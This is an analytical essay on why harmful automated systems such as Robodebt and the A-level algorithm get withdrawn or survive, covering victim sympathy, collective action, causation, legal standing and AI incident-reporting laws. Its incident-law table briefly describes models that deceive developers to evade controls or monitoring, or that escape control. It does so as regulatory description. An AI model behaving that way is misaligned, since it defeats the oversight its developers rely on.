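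There is better evidence that people give less help to larger groups. *Helping one or helping many* (2019), a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 participants, found this for both intended and actual help. But people did not feel significantly less empathic concern for larger groups. The drop in help seemed to depend more on how good people expected to feel about helping and how much difference they thought they could make. These results give little support to the sympathy explanation, and they concern the number of victims, not whether anyone can identify them.

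### From donations to policy

Even a large effect on donations would not apply directly to politics. A donor chooses how much of $5 to give away, while a minister who withdraws a system helps all its victims at once, including those nobody has heard of.

Averages could also hide rare but important cases. The experiments cannot rule out the possibility that most identifiable victims attract no extra sympathy but one in a thousand moves a whole country. One such victim may be enough to end a policy. But people remember Baby Jessica because the response to her was so unusual, so we can learn little from her story about how people respond to most identifiable victims. A government could reasonably expect that any particular victim would not become famous.

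Ostfeld and Mutz (2014), in *Revisiting the Effects of Case Reports in the News*, tested opinions about policy directly. They gave 742 white Americans a news story about immigrants who had entered the country illegally and might face deportation to a military dictatorship. Some versions named the "Lina family", while others described an anonymous group. The researchers also varied how similar the immigrants seemed to the readers. The immigrants either had light skin and were eating onion rings at Roy's Diner, or had dark skin and were eating spicy goat meat at an ethnic food market.

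Naming the family had no overall effect on views about immigration policy. When the family was named, readers who saw the similar one were more favourable to immigration than readers who saw the dissimilar one, but this pattern did not appear when the immigrants were anonymous. The statistical evidence for the difference is fairly weak, but in the replication of Kogut and Ritov's work, American participants similarly offered less to identified children described as Russian than to those described as American.

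Publicity might even turn people against a victim. Ostfeld and Mutz review earlier work by the political scientist Shanto Iyengar, who found that television stories about individual cases could lead viewers to blame the person in the story rather than the government. In their own experiment, however, readers blamed the anonymous group more than the named family. Their experiment is a cleaner test of the effect of naming people, because Iyengar used real news reports that differed in many other ways, but it covered only one issue.

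The three reversals fit reasonably well with the idea that people sympathize more with victims who resemble them. Many voters had children who could have been among the A-level students, while fewer would have identified with people accused of benefit fraud. But the students also had advantages other than public sympathy.

Officials may respond differently from the public. In *Public decisions or private decisions* (2009), the psychologist Tehila Kogut presented educators with dilemmas about school rules. They were more willing to change a policy or bend a rule when they considered it from one identified student's perspective than as a general question. Their choices resemble decisions about automated systems more closely than donations do. The study also suggests that sympathy might not get a policy reversed, because an official can bend the rule for one person and keep it for everyone else,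 as Centrelink did after Madeleine Masterton sued.

### Who has to know the victim

The sympathy explanation concerns victims known to the public. Most people who received a Robodebt never appeared in a newspaper, but many still knew that something had gone wrong. They could ring a legal centre or appeal to a tribunal without any publicity.

People can also be identifiable to an institution without knowing that they are victims. Deanna Amato could not have brought the lawsuit until she learned of the debt, however much compassion the public felt for welfare recipients. Once she knew, she did not have to be young, photogenic or popular to sue, but she did need a claim that a court would hear.

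The experiments leave all this out because their victims cannot act on their own behalf. In Small and Loewenstein's first study, the students who had lost their money sealed their instructions in an envelope and waited to find out what someone else would give them. Rokia could not reply to the donors or take Save the Children to court, whereas the A-level students and the Dutch parents could protest or find a lawyer.

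Roger Taylor's remark that opinion changes when people feel the impact "at an individual level" may therefore have little to do with compassion for strangers. Students who lost grades and their parents were angry about harm to themselves or their own families, so they didn't need a newspaper photograph of a victim to make the problem vivid.

The argument about gradual harm is weak if it rests on public sympathy. The best evidence suggests that identifying a victim does little, on average, to make strangers more generous. Sympathy would also be fairly easy to arouse, since campaigners against a slow, diffuse harm could look for one appealing person who seemed to have suffered from it and put that person on a poster. Finding thousands of people who know what they have lost and will spend months trying to get it back would be much harder. The case that victims matter therefore has to rest mainly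 on what those people do.

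## Concentrated losses and the decision to complain

People who have lost a lot have a reason to act whether or not strangers feel sorry for them. An Australian with a false debt of several thousand dollars could save that money by getting the debt cancelled, but someone who has lost the price of a coffee gains almost nothing by complaining. If this difference is big enough, it could explain why the famous reversals followed concentrated harm.

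### What a complaint is worth

Suppose a faulty system costs people £100 million in total. The loss might fall on 10,000 people, who lose £10,000 each, or on 50 million people, who lose £2 each. Making a complaint costs £300 in fees and lost working time, and has a 5% chance of recovering the money. (All these figures are invented.) The expected value of complaining is the chance of success multiplied by the loss:

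- For someone who has lost £10,000, it is 0.05 × £10,000, or £500. That is £200 more than the complaint costs.
- For someone who has lost £2, it is 0.05 × £2, or £0.10. That is £299.90 less than the complaint costs.

The £100 million total does not affect either decision. Complaining is worthwhile only if a person's own loss is greater than the cost of complaining divided by the chance of success, which here is £300 ÷ 0.05, or £6,000. If disputing a Robodebt had cost $300 and had the same 5% chance of success, the average debt of about $4,000 would not have been worth disputing. This makes it less surprising that so few of the false debts reached a tribunal.

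Help can lower this threshold. If a free adviser reduces the cost of complaining to £50 and raises the chance of success to 10%, complaining becomes worthwhile for any loss above £500. But no adviser can do much for someone who has lost £2, because even a complaint that was certain to succeed would be worthwhile only if it cost less than £2.

### Getting the money back and ending the system

Someone who complains is usually trying to recover their own money, whereas withdrawing the system helps everyone it would have harmed, including people who did nothing to bring the withdrawal about. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that this is why people who share an interest often fail to act on it. Unless the group is small, or its members are forced to contribute or separately rewarded for doing so, "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to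 achieve their common or group interests".

To see why, suppose the system in the same example will cause another £100 million of losses next year, and a £300 donation to a campaign raises the chance of stopping it by one in 10,000. The donation is worth £10,000 to the victims as a whole, but only £1 to a donor who would otherwise lose £10,000, and a fiftieth of a penny to one who would lose £2. Neither has a selfish reason to give, and both would rather somebody else paid.

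A concentrated loss gives people a good reason to try to get their money back, but not necessarily to campaign against the system. If they get the system withdrawn, it may be as a by-product of their separate claims, which can cost the operator more than the system saves or lead to a court ruling that applies to everybody.

Olson thought group size mattered for three reasons. In a larger group, each person gets a smaller share of the benefit, a few members are less likely to gain enough to justify providing it for everyone, and organising takes more money and effort. In the smallest groups, one member may gain so much that it is worth providing the benefit alone. Ten thousand people are a large group by this standard, however much each of them has lost. Olson's examples of "forgotten groups" included taxpayers and consumers, but also migrant farm workers, who had urgent interests in common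 and no lobby.

### Who would oppose a withdrawal

A campaign's prospects also depend on what its opponents stand to lose. The political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by whether their costs and benefits fall heavily on a few people or thinly on many. This gives four kinds of politics, which DeLong (1982) sets out in *Models of Regulation*, a review of Wilson's book *The Politics of Regulation*. Wilson wrote about regulation in general, but the table below applies his scheme to decisions to withdraw, repair or restrict an automated system.

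| Who would gain | Who would pay | Wilson's term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few people, a lot each | Many people, a little each | Client politics | Withdrawing an algorithm that falsely accuses benefit claimants of fraud |
| Many people, a little each | A few people, a lot each | Entrepreneurial politics | Restricting a popular chatbot that distorts what the public believes |
| A few people, a lot each | A few people, a lot each | Interest group politics | Limiting the use of AI in screenwriting |
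| Many people, a little each | Many people, a little each | Majoritarian politics | Repairing the tool that underpays two million people by £2 a month |

The dispute over Robodebt was closer to interest group politics than to client politics, with welfare recipients on one side and the Australian government on the other. The government had already counted on large savings from the scheme, and the ministers who defended it had reputations to protect. In client politics, a small group often gets its way because nobody else loses enough to object. If only taxpayers had stood to lose, each would have lost a tiny share of the savings, and the people the algorithm falsely accused should have found it fairly easy to get rid of it.

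The chatbot is a harder case for reformers. Entrepreneurial politics is named after the politician or campaigner who takes up a cause for an unorganised public. The company that runs the chatbot can defend its interests without such a person. If the chatbot earns it £50 million a year, it can justify spending millions on lawyers and lobbyists, while 50 million people who lose £100 million between them may spend nothing. Some users may also side with the company, and a few may care a great deal, like those who campaigned to keep GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot model.

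The legal scholar Wansley (2015) suggests that when powerful private interests oppose a regulation that would benefit the public, the best strategy is sometimes to "fight fire with fire". For a chatbot, this could mean finding a business that the distortion also hurts, such as a publisher or a competitor. A rival with £20 million at stake might complain even if 50 million people with £2 each at stake would not, although it would presumably stop once its own problem was solved.

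Campaigns for diffuse benefits can still succeed. Melnick, a political scientist at Boston College, describes clean air as a classic case for Olson's theory because each citizen gains a little while a fairly small number of companies bear most of the cost. Yet in 1982 DeLong described explosive growth in American environmental, health and safety, and consumer protection regulation over the previous fifteen years. That growth began at about the time Olson was explaining why consumers had no organisation to match the producers'.

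The table also assumes that people know who will gain and who will lose. DeLong mentions the legal scholar Peter Schuck's objection that often nobody knows. This is a bigger problem for the chatbot than for the fraud algorithm. A claimant can add up the payments that have stopped, but until somebody measures the chatbot's effect on what people believe, the public cannot tell whether it would gain from a restriction.

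### Noticing, blaming and claiming

People often don't know that they have lost anything. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1981), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, divide the path from an injury to a complaint into three steps:

1. **Naming** is recognising that an experience was an injury. Shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation used to take it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became a basis for compensation claims only when they began to see this as a problem.
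2. **Blaming** is holding somebody responsible for the injury and believing that something could be done about it. At this point the person has a grievance.
3. **Claiming** is asking whoever seems responsible for a remedy. If they refuse, or delay for so long that it amounts to a refusal, the claim becomes a dispute.

Felstiner and colleagues write that only a small fraction of injuries become disputes, and that most of the others never get past the early stages of that process. They give the example of people who live downwind of a nuclear test site. Some have cancer and do not know it, and those responsible for the radiation may be able to influence what the residents find out.

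Automated decisions can stop people at each step toward a complaint. Suppose a company's hiring software wrongly rejects an applicant. Most applicants are rejected, so this one may assume that somebody better applied. An applicant who does suspect a mistake may blame the recruiter, or a badly written CV. Felstiner and colleagues note that people who blame themselves are less likely to see an experience as an injury, and less likely to complain if they do.

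New York City tries to address part of this problem with a law that requires employers to tell job candidates when they use an automated hiring tool (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024). An unsuccessful candidate then knows that a tool may have contributed to the rejection, but may still have no way to show that it was wrong. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) similarly describes a loan applicant who learns that they were refused because of a short credit history and too much debt, but who has no access to the evidence needed to challenge the decision.

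Many people do not know that such systems exist. In a British survey by the research organisation NatCen, 93% of adults had heard of driverless cars and 90% of facial recognition in policing, but only 24% had heard of AI in loan decisions and 18% of AI in welfare assessments. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) notes that technologies for assessing welfare claims and loans are already in use, though people discuss them less.

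These figures matter more for whom people blame than for whether they notice a harm. Claimants will notice when their payments stop, and they can dispute the decision without knowing that software made it, but they may blame a clerk.

A distorted belief is harder to notice than a missing payment. People whom a chatbot has misled about a political question will usually feel well informed, and they will not complain while they still believe what it told them. Once they recognise that the belief is false, they no longer hold it. They might still be angry at having been misled, but they would have less to recover.

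It is hard to measure how many people drop out at this first step. Miller and Sarat, in *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes*, used a survey of American households to estimate how often people had grievances and how many of these became claims and disputes. But *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts* points out that such research cannot record injuries that people never perceived. A system could therefore draw few complaints either because it works well or because its victims haven't noticed what it does.

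Publicity can help people to recognise an injury. Felstiner and colleagues describe a television programme in Chicago on which a woman talked about winning damages from the police after a strip search during a routine traffic stop. Hundreds of women rang the station with similar stories. This suggests that an identifiable victim can matter even if the public feels no special sympathy, because other victims may learn from the story that they too have a claim. The callers in Chicago could make that connection because they already knew that the police had searched them. Viewers who saw a story about one person misled by a chatbot would still not know which of their own beliefs to doubt.

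### Pooling small losses

People who have each lost very little can sometimes act together. If 50 million people have lost £2 each, a lawyer could bring a class action for the whole £100 million. With a 5% chance of winning and a fee of 20% of the award, the case would be worth £1 million to the lawyer, who might well take it if it cost less. None of the clients would spend £300 to get £2 back, but the class action gives the lawyer a large stake in recovering their losses.

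This works best when a court can value the losses in money. It helps much less when people have only become slightly worse informed, and the lawyer's interests may also differ from theirs. Felstiner and colleagues observe that some victims of a dangerous product want the manufacturer to make it safer, but that courts award only money for such unintentional injuries, and that lawyers have their own reason to prefer money because their fees come out of it.

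Unions have a different advantage in that their members are already organised. Olson argued that large lobbying groups are often by-products of organisations that attract or compel members for other reasons. A union that exists to negotiate wages can take up a dispute about AI without first finding members and persuading them to pay.

Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 disputes over AI in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*. Unions, professional associations and groups of employees often objected to AI before it had done any immediate harm, and campaign groups acted for whole populations when the harm was diffuse. After years of pressure from civil society groups, Germany's constitutional court struck down the legal provisions behind a police data-analysis system in the state of Hesse.

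Pi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that diffuse harms appear harder to contest. Institutions settled four of the disputes within a year, including those over the A-level grades and an algorithm that Stanford University used to distribute COVID-19 vaccines. In all four, the harm was immediate, people could easily see who had caused it, and the institution had an alternative it could easily adopt. Campaigns against facial recognition on the São Paulo metro, a Google contract with the Israeli government and the race to develop more powerful AI all attracted attention but achieved much less. In those three cases, the harm had mostly not happened yet, and the demands threatened something the institution cared about a great deal.

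The quick successes had several advantages at once, so they do not show how much concentrated harm contributed. The study also included only disputes in which somebody made specific demands of an identifiable opponent, so it can show that campaign groups sometimes take up diffuse harms, but not how many nobody takes up.

### Acting on principle

The calculations so far assume that people care only about their own money. Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities share resources, notes that Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis". The strict form of the thesis is clearly false, since people vote, give to charity and write angry letters about very small sums. Olson's partial answer was that many people don't notice the effort of voting or signing a petition, so they will do it for a cause they would never give money to.

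A stronger objection, from the sociologist Pamela Oliver, is that larger groups have more resources and more people who might contribute. If 5% of the 10,000 people who lost £10,000 each complain, there will be 500 complaints. Among 50 million people who lost £2 each, only one in 100,000 would need to complain to reach the same number. The diffuse loss could therefore lead to as many complaints even if each victim were 5,000 times less likely to complain.

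This is a serious problem for the claim that diffuse harms produce no complaints, because one person in 100,000 could plausibly be stubborn or public-spirited enough to spend £300 on a matter of principle. But those 500 people still have to notice the loss, and they have to do more than complain if the operator refuses. An official may also find it easier to dismiss 500 complaints about £2 than 500 about £10,000. Oliver's point is strongest for harms that are easy to notice, such as a small overcharge that appears on everyone's bill.

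### Poor claimants and private settlements

People who have lost a lot may still be unable to afford to complain. The £300 complaint has a positive expected value for someone who has lost £10,000, but it still fails 95% of the time, and a family whose benefits have stopped may not have £300 to risk. Legal aid can solve this for people who know they have a case. But Felstiner and colleagues suspect that inequality has already affected who notices an injury and who blames somebody for it, so free lawyers may mostly help people who have done both.

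Poor claimants who go to court and win may still wait years for a result. Pi and colleagues describe a lawsuit in Idaho over the formula the state used to set budgets under Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The state claimed that the formula was a trade secret. The plaintiffs argued that the state had denied them a fair chance to challenge cuts to their budgets. In 2017 they secured a commitment to replace the formula, but the state had still not finished doing so by 2026.

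An operator can also settle individual complaints and keep the system, as Centrelink did when it wiped Madeleine Masterton's debt. If all 10,000 people in the example complained and 5% of them succeeded, the operator would repay £5 million of the £100 million they had lost. In Arkansas, an algorithm substantially cut home-care hours for nearly half of the Medicaid recipients it assessed. According to Pi and colleagues, officials made exceptions for individual plaintiffs but resisted auditing or changing the algorithm, and they abandoned it only after further lawsuits and a public outcry.

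These settlements can repay a person's loss without ending the system that caused it. A private offer is worth the most to the people who have the most to gain from complaining. Anyone who wants a ruling that covers everybody else may have to turn down the money, and few people who have just lost their benefits can afford to.

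## Attribution: tracing harm to a system and bringing a claim

Even a claimant who can afford to turn down a settlement has to show that the system caused the loss. This was easy for Deanna Amato, whose payslips showed where Robodebt had gone wrong. It is much harder when a system only increases the rate of a common misfortune. A lawyer may then be able to prove that the system has harmed thousands of people without being able to prove that the client is one of them.

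### Five thousand extra refusals

Epidemiologists face this problem constantly. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), written for American judges, distinguishes general causation, which is whether something can cause a disease at all, from individual causation, which is whether it caused the disease in a particular person. Lawyers usually call the second specific causation. *Differential Etiology*, by Sanders, Faigman and colleagues, explains that people who sue over a toxic substance have to prove both, although the scientific evidence comes mostly from studies of groups.

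The same problem can arise in a benefits office. Suppose, using invented figures, that an office would refuse 20,000 of 100,000 applicants without a screening tool but refuses 25,000 with it. The tool has caused at least 5,000 refusals, so general causation is clear. If the tool only adds refusals, the office would have refused the other 20,000 people anyway, so each refused applicant has a one in five chance of having been refused because of the tool.

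A person claiming compensation usually has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the loss, so a 20% chance is not enough. All 25,000 applicants could sue and lose, even if everyone in court agreed that the tool had harmed 5,000 of them.

The general formula uses the relative risk, or RR, which is the ratio of the two refusal rates:

probability that the tool caused a given refusal = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

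Here RR is 25% ÷ 20%, or 1.25, and the formula gives 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 20%. For every refusal that would have happened anyway, there are now 1.25 refusals, of which 0.25 are extra.

Courts care about a doubled rate because the probability that the alleged cause produced a given case reaches 50% at a relative risk of 2. At that point, the alleged cause accounts for as many cases as all the background causes together, so it is the more likely explanation only when the relative risk is above 2. A 2004 federal ruling on silicone breast implants, quoted on the lawyer's blog Schachtman Law, explains this reasoning. Some courts accept a smaller increase if other evidence points to the same cause.

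This threshold can produce strange results. If the tool raised refusals to 39,000, it would have caused 19,000 of them, but each refused applicant's chance of being a victim would be 49%, so nobody could win on the statistics alone. If it raised refusals to 41,000, the chance would be 51% and all 41,000 could win, including the 20,000 people whom the office would have refused without the tool.

A court could instead order the operator to pay every applicant in proportion to the probability that the system harmed them. If a wrongful refusal costs an applicant £1,000, each of the 25,000 applicants in the original example would receive £200. The total would be £5 million, the same amount the 5,000 victims lost. The operator would pay for all the damage it had done, but four-fifths of the money would go to people it had not harmed.

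### What the formula assumes

The two refusal rates have to come from comparable applicants. If the office introduced the tool during a recession, the applicants may have changed too, so the tool might not explain all of the difference between the rates. An office that kept no record of its earlier decisions may be unable to calculate RR.

The formula also assumes that the tool never approved anyone whom the staff would have refused. If it approved 3,000 such people, it must have refused 8,000 whom the staff would have approved in order to reach 25,000 refusals. Each refused applicant's chance of being a victim then rises to 8,000 ÷ 25,000, or 32%. The 20% figure is therefore a minimum, as long as the comparison between the two rates is fair.

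The formula treats all refused applicants alike, which may be a mistake. Suppose 10,000 of the applicants work part time. The office would refuse 1,000 of them without the tool and refuses 4,000 with it, so RR is 4 and a refused part-time worker has a 75% chance of being a victim. Among the other 90,000 applicants, refusals rise only from 19,000 to 21,000, so the chance is less than 10%. The totals are unchanged, but the 4,000 refused part-time workers now have a strong case.

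Whether a victim can be identified or is known only as part of a statistic can depend on what data someone has collected. A careful study of the tool's records could give the part-time workers a case, but it would make things worse for the 2,000 other people the tool harmed.

There is also a way to avoid the calculation. Amato's lawyers challenged the method that the government had used to calculate the debt. People who challenge an official decision can often win by showing that the office reached it unlawfully, without proving that a lawful process would have gone their way. If the screening tool was unlawful, all 25,000 applicants might be able to have their refusals set aside and ask for a new decision. (English courts normally refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same, so the statistics could still matter.)

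This makes the one-in-five problem much less serious for government decisions. It does not help people a chatbot has misinformed, because the company has made no decision about them that a court could set aside.

### Who is allowed to sue

American federal courts also require standing. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, a plaintiff must have suffered an injury in fact that is traceable to what the defendant did and that a favourable judgment can redress.

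In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), an environmental group challenged a rule that exempted American-funded projects abroad from a duty to consult about endangered species. Two of its members had travelled to Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to return to see endangered animals there. The Supreme Court held that an intention to return "some day" did not make their injury imminent, though the danger to the animals did not depend on their travel plans. Justice Kennedy, who agreed with the result, acknowledged that it might seem trivial to require them to buy plane tickets first.

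Congress had passed a law that let any person sue in such cases, but the Court still rejected the lawsuit. It held that Congress cannot turn the public's general interest in lawful government into a right that each citizen can enforce in court. The ruling is a serious obstacle for anyone who wants to sue over damage to public knowledge, and American legislators cannot simply remove it.

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned software that TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, used to compare people's first and last names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. Sergio Ramirez learned of the resulting alert when a car dealer refused to sell him a car. According to Pierce Atwood's *Supreme Court Addresses Concrete Harm, Limits Standing in FCRA Class Action*, the class action covered 8,185 people, but TransUnion had sent reports on only 1,853 of them to third parties.

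By five votes to four, the Court held that only those 1,853 people could claim damages for the false alerts. The same software had put the same kind of alert in the other 6,332 people's files, but no business had seen it. JD Supra quotes the majority's summary, "No concrete harm, no standing." A risk of future harm was not enough for damages, although the Court accepted that a serious and imminent risk can justify an order to prevent the harm.

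The 6,332 were easy to identify, and nobody doubted which system had mislabelled them. So people can be unable to sue even when they are identifiable and the cause of their complaint is clear. But the ruling mostly affected how much money TransUnion had to pay. One person with standing may be enough to get a court to examine a system, and here there were 1,853. A harm that gives nobody standing would not get a system examined this way.

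An American association can sue on behalf of its members, but this does not help much with statistical victims. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), environmental groups challenged rules that limited public comment on some Forest Service projects. Five justices required the groups to identify at least one member whom the rules would harm. The other four thought it was enough that the Sierra Club had hundreds of thousands of members, some of whom would almost certainly visit an affected forest.

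Dutch law is more permissive, allowing a foundation or association that meets certain conditions to sue to protect a general interest without finding a member who has suffered a personal injury. The environmental foundation Urgenda sued this way and won an order requiring the Dutch government to cut greenhouse gas emissions faster. The Supreme Court upheld the order in 2019. Civil society groups also sued this way over SyRI, the welfare-fraud detection system.

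American courts sometimes hear cases about diffuse harms. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court let Massachusetts challenge the federal government's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. Climate change affects almost everybody, and American cars are only one of its causes, but the state owned coastline that it was losing to the rising sea. A state that wanted to sue over a decline in public knowledge would have to show a similarly concrete loss of its own.

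### Many possible culprits

Even a clear injury can be hard to attribute to one party when several contributed to it. One company may supply a benefits office with its screening tool and another with the data. A manager sets the risk score above which the office refuses a claim, and a caseworker signs the refusal letter. Each can truthfully say that the refusal would not have happened without the others.

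Harm to public knowledge may involve people who have never dealt with each other. Thomas and Bartolo point out that an algorithm can do damage through its connections with others, such as advertisers and commercial media. For example, one company's chatbot might invent a claim, a website might publish it, and another company's chatbot might then repeat it, citing the website. By the time a voter reads the claim, it may be impossible to say who is responsible.

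Courts have sometimes allowed claims when the people harmed could not identify which company was responsible. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California considered claims by women whose mothers had taken DES, a drug that could cause cancer in daughters exposed to it before birth. Many companies had sold the same drug, so the women often could not find out which one had made the pills. The court allowed them to claim from the manufacturers in proportion to each one's market share.

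A market-share rule like the one in the DES cases could divide damages for a false statement among several chatbot companies. But the women in those cases knew they were ill, and a court would still need a plaintiff who could show what they had lost.

### What counts as an AI incident

A regulator can act without a lawsuit, but only if it knows about the problem. Several new laws therefore require AI companies to report incidents, and the laws' definitions of an incident show which harms legislators had in mind.

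The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident", and DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition in full. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which apply to developers of the largest AI models, use "critical safety incident". Their definitions are the same in substance, so the table below treats them together. The definitions come from AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), which is a copy of the Californian law, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

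| Law | What companies must report | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health | One person is enough |
| EU AI Act | Disruption of critical infrastructure | No injury, but the disruption must be serious and irreversible |
| EU AI Act | Breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights | No injury or minimum amount of damage |
| EU AI Act | Harm to property or the environment | No injury, but the harm must be serious |
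| SB 53 and RAISE | Theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves | Death or bodily injury |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Harm from a "catastrophic risk" that comes true | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |
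| SB 53 and RAISE | A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | None, but it must show a materially increased catastrophic risk |

The last category is the only one in the American laws that requires no actual harm. But the developer must still judge whether the deception makes a catastrophe more likely, and "catastrophe" is defined by the same threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. The catastrophe must also come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

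None of these definitions would cover a chatbot that left a whole country slightly worse informed each year, however much damage it eventually did. Most of the harms behind the famous reversals would not meet them either. For example, if one of the largest models had scored the Dutch parents by nationality, its developer would have had nothing to report in California unless someone had suffered bodily injury through theft of the model or loss of control over it.

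The EU definition would fit the Dutch parents' case better, because unlawful discrimination may well breach duties that protect fundamental rights. However, DLA Piper notes that the act leaves many terms vague or undefined. The company also has to notice the breach. *Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, places the main duty on providers of high-risk systems, which include tools for deciding who gets public benefits. EU legislators have since postponed the main rules for many of these systems to 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

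The American definitions used to be broader. An early version of the RAISE Act in the New York State Senate covered a model acting on its own initiative, the theft of its weights and the critical failure of its controls, even if nobody was hurt, provided the event was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. A later version still counted evidence of increased risk, according to Willkie (2025). Amendments that the governor signed in March 2026 then brought the act into line with California's, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). An analysis of SB 53 for the California Legislature lists a similar change, which limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

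With these changes, regulators may hear about fewer near misses. The changes probably make little difference to gradual harm, because the earlier New York bill also defined critical harm by deaths, serious injuries and large financial losses. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), would probably make little difference to gradual harm either. It would require developers to report loss of control over a model without waiting for an injury, but the catastrophes it describes are also sudden.

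A report might not help the victims much either. Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymised summaries. New York's act does not give private citizens a right to sue over violations. But members of the public can report an incident without showing that it hurt them.

Regulators have also asked about incidents without waiting for a catastrophe. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. But Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, warns that companies may not have to report future incidents like a recent one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These incidents are all events with a date, and a slow change in what people believe may never produce such an event.

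### Harm to society as such

Some legal scholars want the law to recognise harm to society as a whole. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, distinguishes individual harm, collective harm to a group of people, and societal harm to an interest that the whole society shares. An algorithm that wrongly denies benefits to one migrant causes individual harm, and one that does so to thousands causes collective harm. The harm is societal if people stop believing that the state treats citizens equally, and it can affect people who have never claimed a benefit.

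Smuha's solution borrows from environmental law. Operators would have to assess the effects of their systems and let the public comment, while independent bodies would monitor the effects afterwards. Citizens would have the right to obtain information, take part in public decisions about AI and go to court, all without showing that AI had harmed them personally. In the United States, *Lujan* would make it difficult to sue in federal court without showing such harm.

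*Regulating Algorithmic Harms* (Lu, 2024) also supports impact assessments, but combines them with individual rights over AI systems and a duty to disclose the harm those systems do. Lu thinks disclosure matters most where the harm is intangible and far-reaching. It could give a grievance to people who do not know they are victims. Smuha's proposals would also work where there are no such people, so they seem more useful for a harm like the slow loss of public knowledge.

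Both approaches depend on somebody being able to recognise the harm. An inspector can measure the mercury in a river and compare it with a legal limit, but there is no agreed limit for how misinformed a country may become. A company could therefore write a long impact assessment without committing itself to anything a critic could check.

*Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by the Swedish trade agency Kommerskollegium, argues that EU rules overlook the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems because they concentrate on technical risks, illegal content and individual harm. This reasonably describes the incident definitions but is too harsh on EU law overall. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include negative effects on society as a whole. The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, has required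 such assessments since 2023.

### Platforms that have to look for harm

The Digital Services Act's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, each company has to assess the systemic risks of its service, including actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and elections. It then has to reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. The Commission can investigate without a complaint and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

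Chatbots come under these rules only if they count as such a service or form part of one. In 2026 the EU also gave its AI Office exclusive power under the AI Act to supervise AI systems built into very large platforms and search engines, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The European Commission's clearest early success concerned TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok launched it in France and Spain in April 2024. The Commission opened proceedings because the company had not assessed the risks before the launch, and because the rewards might be addictive, especially for children. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later, and in August made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU.

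TikTok withdrew the TikTok Lite rewards scheme without anyone having to come forward as a victim. This counts against the claim that companies withdraw systems only when they harm identifiable people, but it is an imperfect counterexample because TikTok kept the algorithm that chooses the videos. The scheme was also only a few weeks old, so giving it up was much cheaper than changing a feature the business depended on.

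In December 2025 the European Commission imposed its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million on the social network X. The fine was for a misleading verification badge, an inadequate database of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. Officials can establish all three faults by examining the service, without measuring its effect on public debate. Better access to data could eventually help researchers measure that effect.

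In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risks of its addictive design, including endless scrolling and autoplay. This went further than the TikTok Lite case because it concerned the main app. But the Commission was again worried mostly about users' health, which doctors and psychologists have at least some accepted ways to measure.

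Harm to civic discourse has been harder to trace to a system. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after allegations of a covert campaign on TikTok. Within two weeks, the European Commission opened proceedings against the company over how it had handled risks to elections. By the start of 2026, Romania had rerun the election, but the Commission had still not reached a final decision.

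## News hooks and political attention

Officials can know about a harm for years before anyone makes them answer for it. By the end of 2017, the Australian government had heard most of the case against Robodebt, and managers at the Dutch tax office had Sandra Palmen's memo, but neither changed course. Political scientists use the term "agenda" for the problems that officials are seriously working on at a given time, and have studied for half a century how a problem gets onto it. Their explanations usually involve an event that happened on a particular date, which a gradual harm may never produce.

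### How a problem gets onto the agenda

The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public attention to most American social problems goes through an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. A bad situation exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public takes little notice.
2. The public suddenly becomes alarmed, often after dramatic events, and expects somebody to solve the problem quickly.
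3. People realise that a solution would be expensive, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem.
4. They become discouraged, anxious or bored, and a newer problem takes over.
5. The old problem gets only occasional attention, but the organisations and programmes that the government created for it usually survive.

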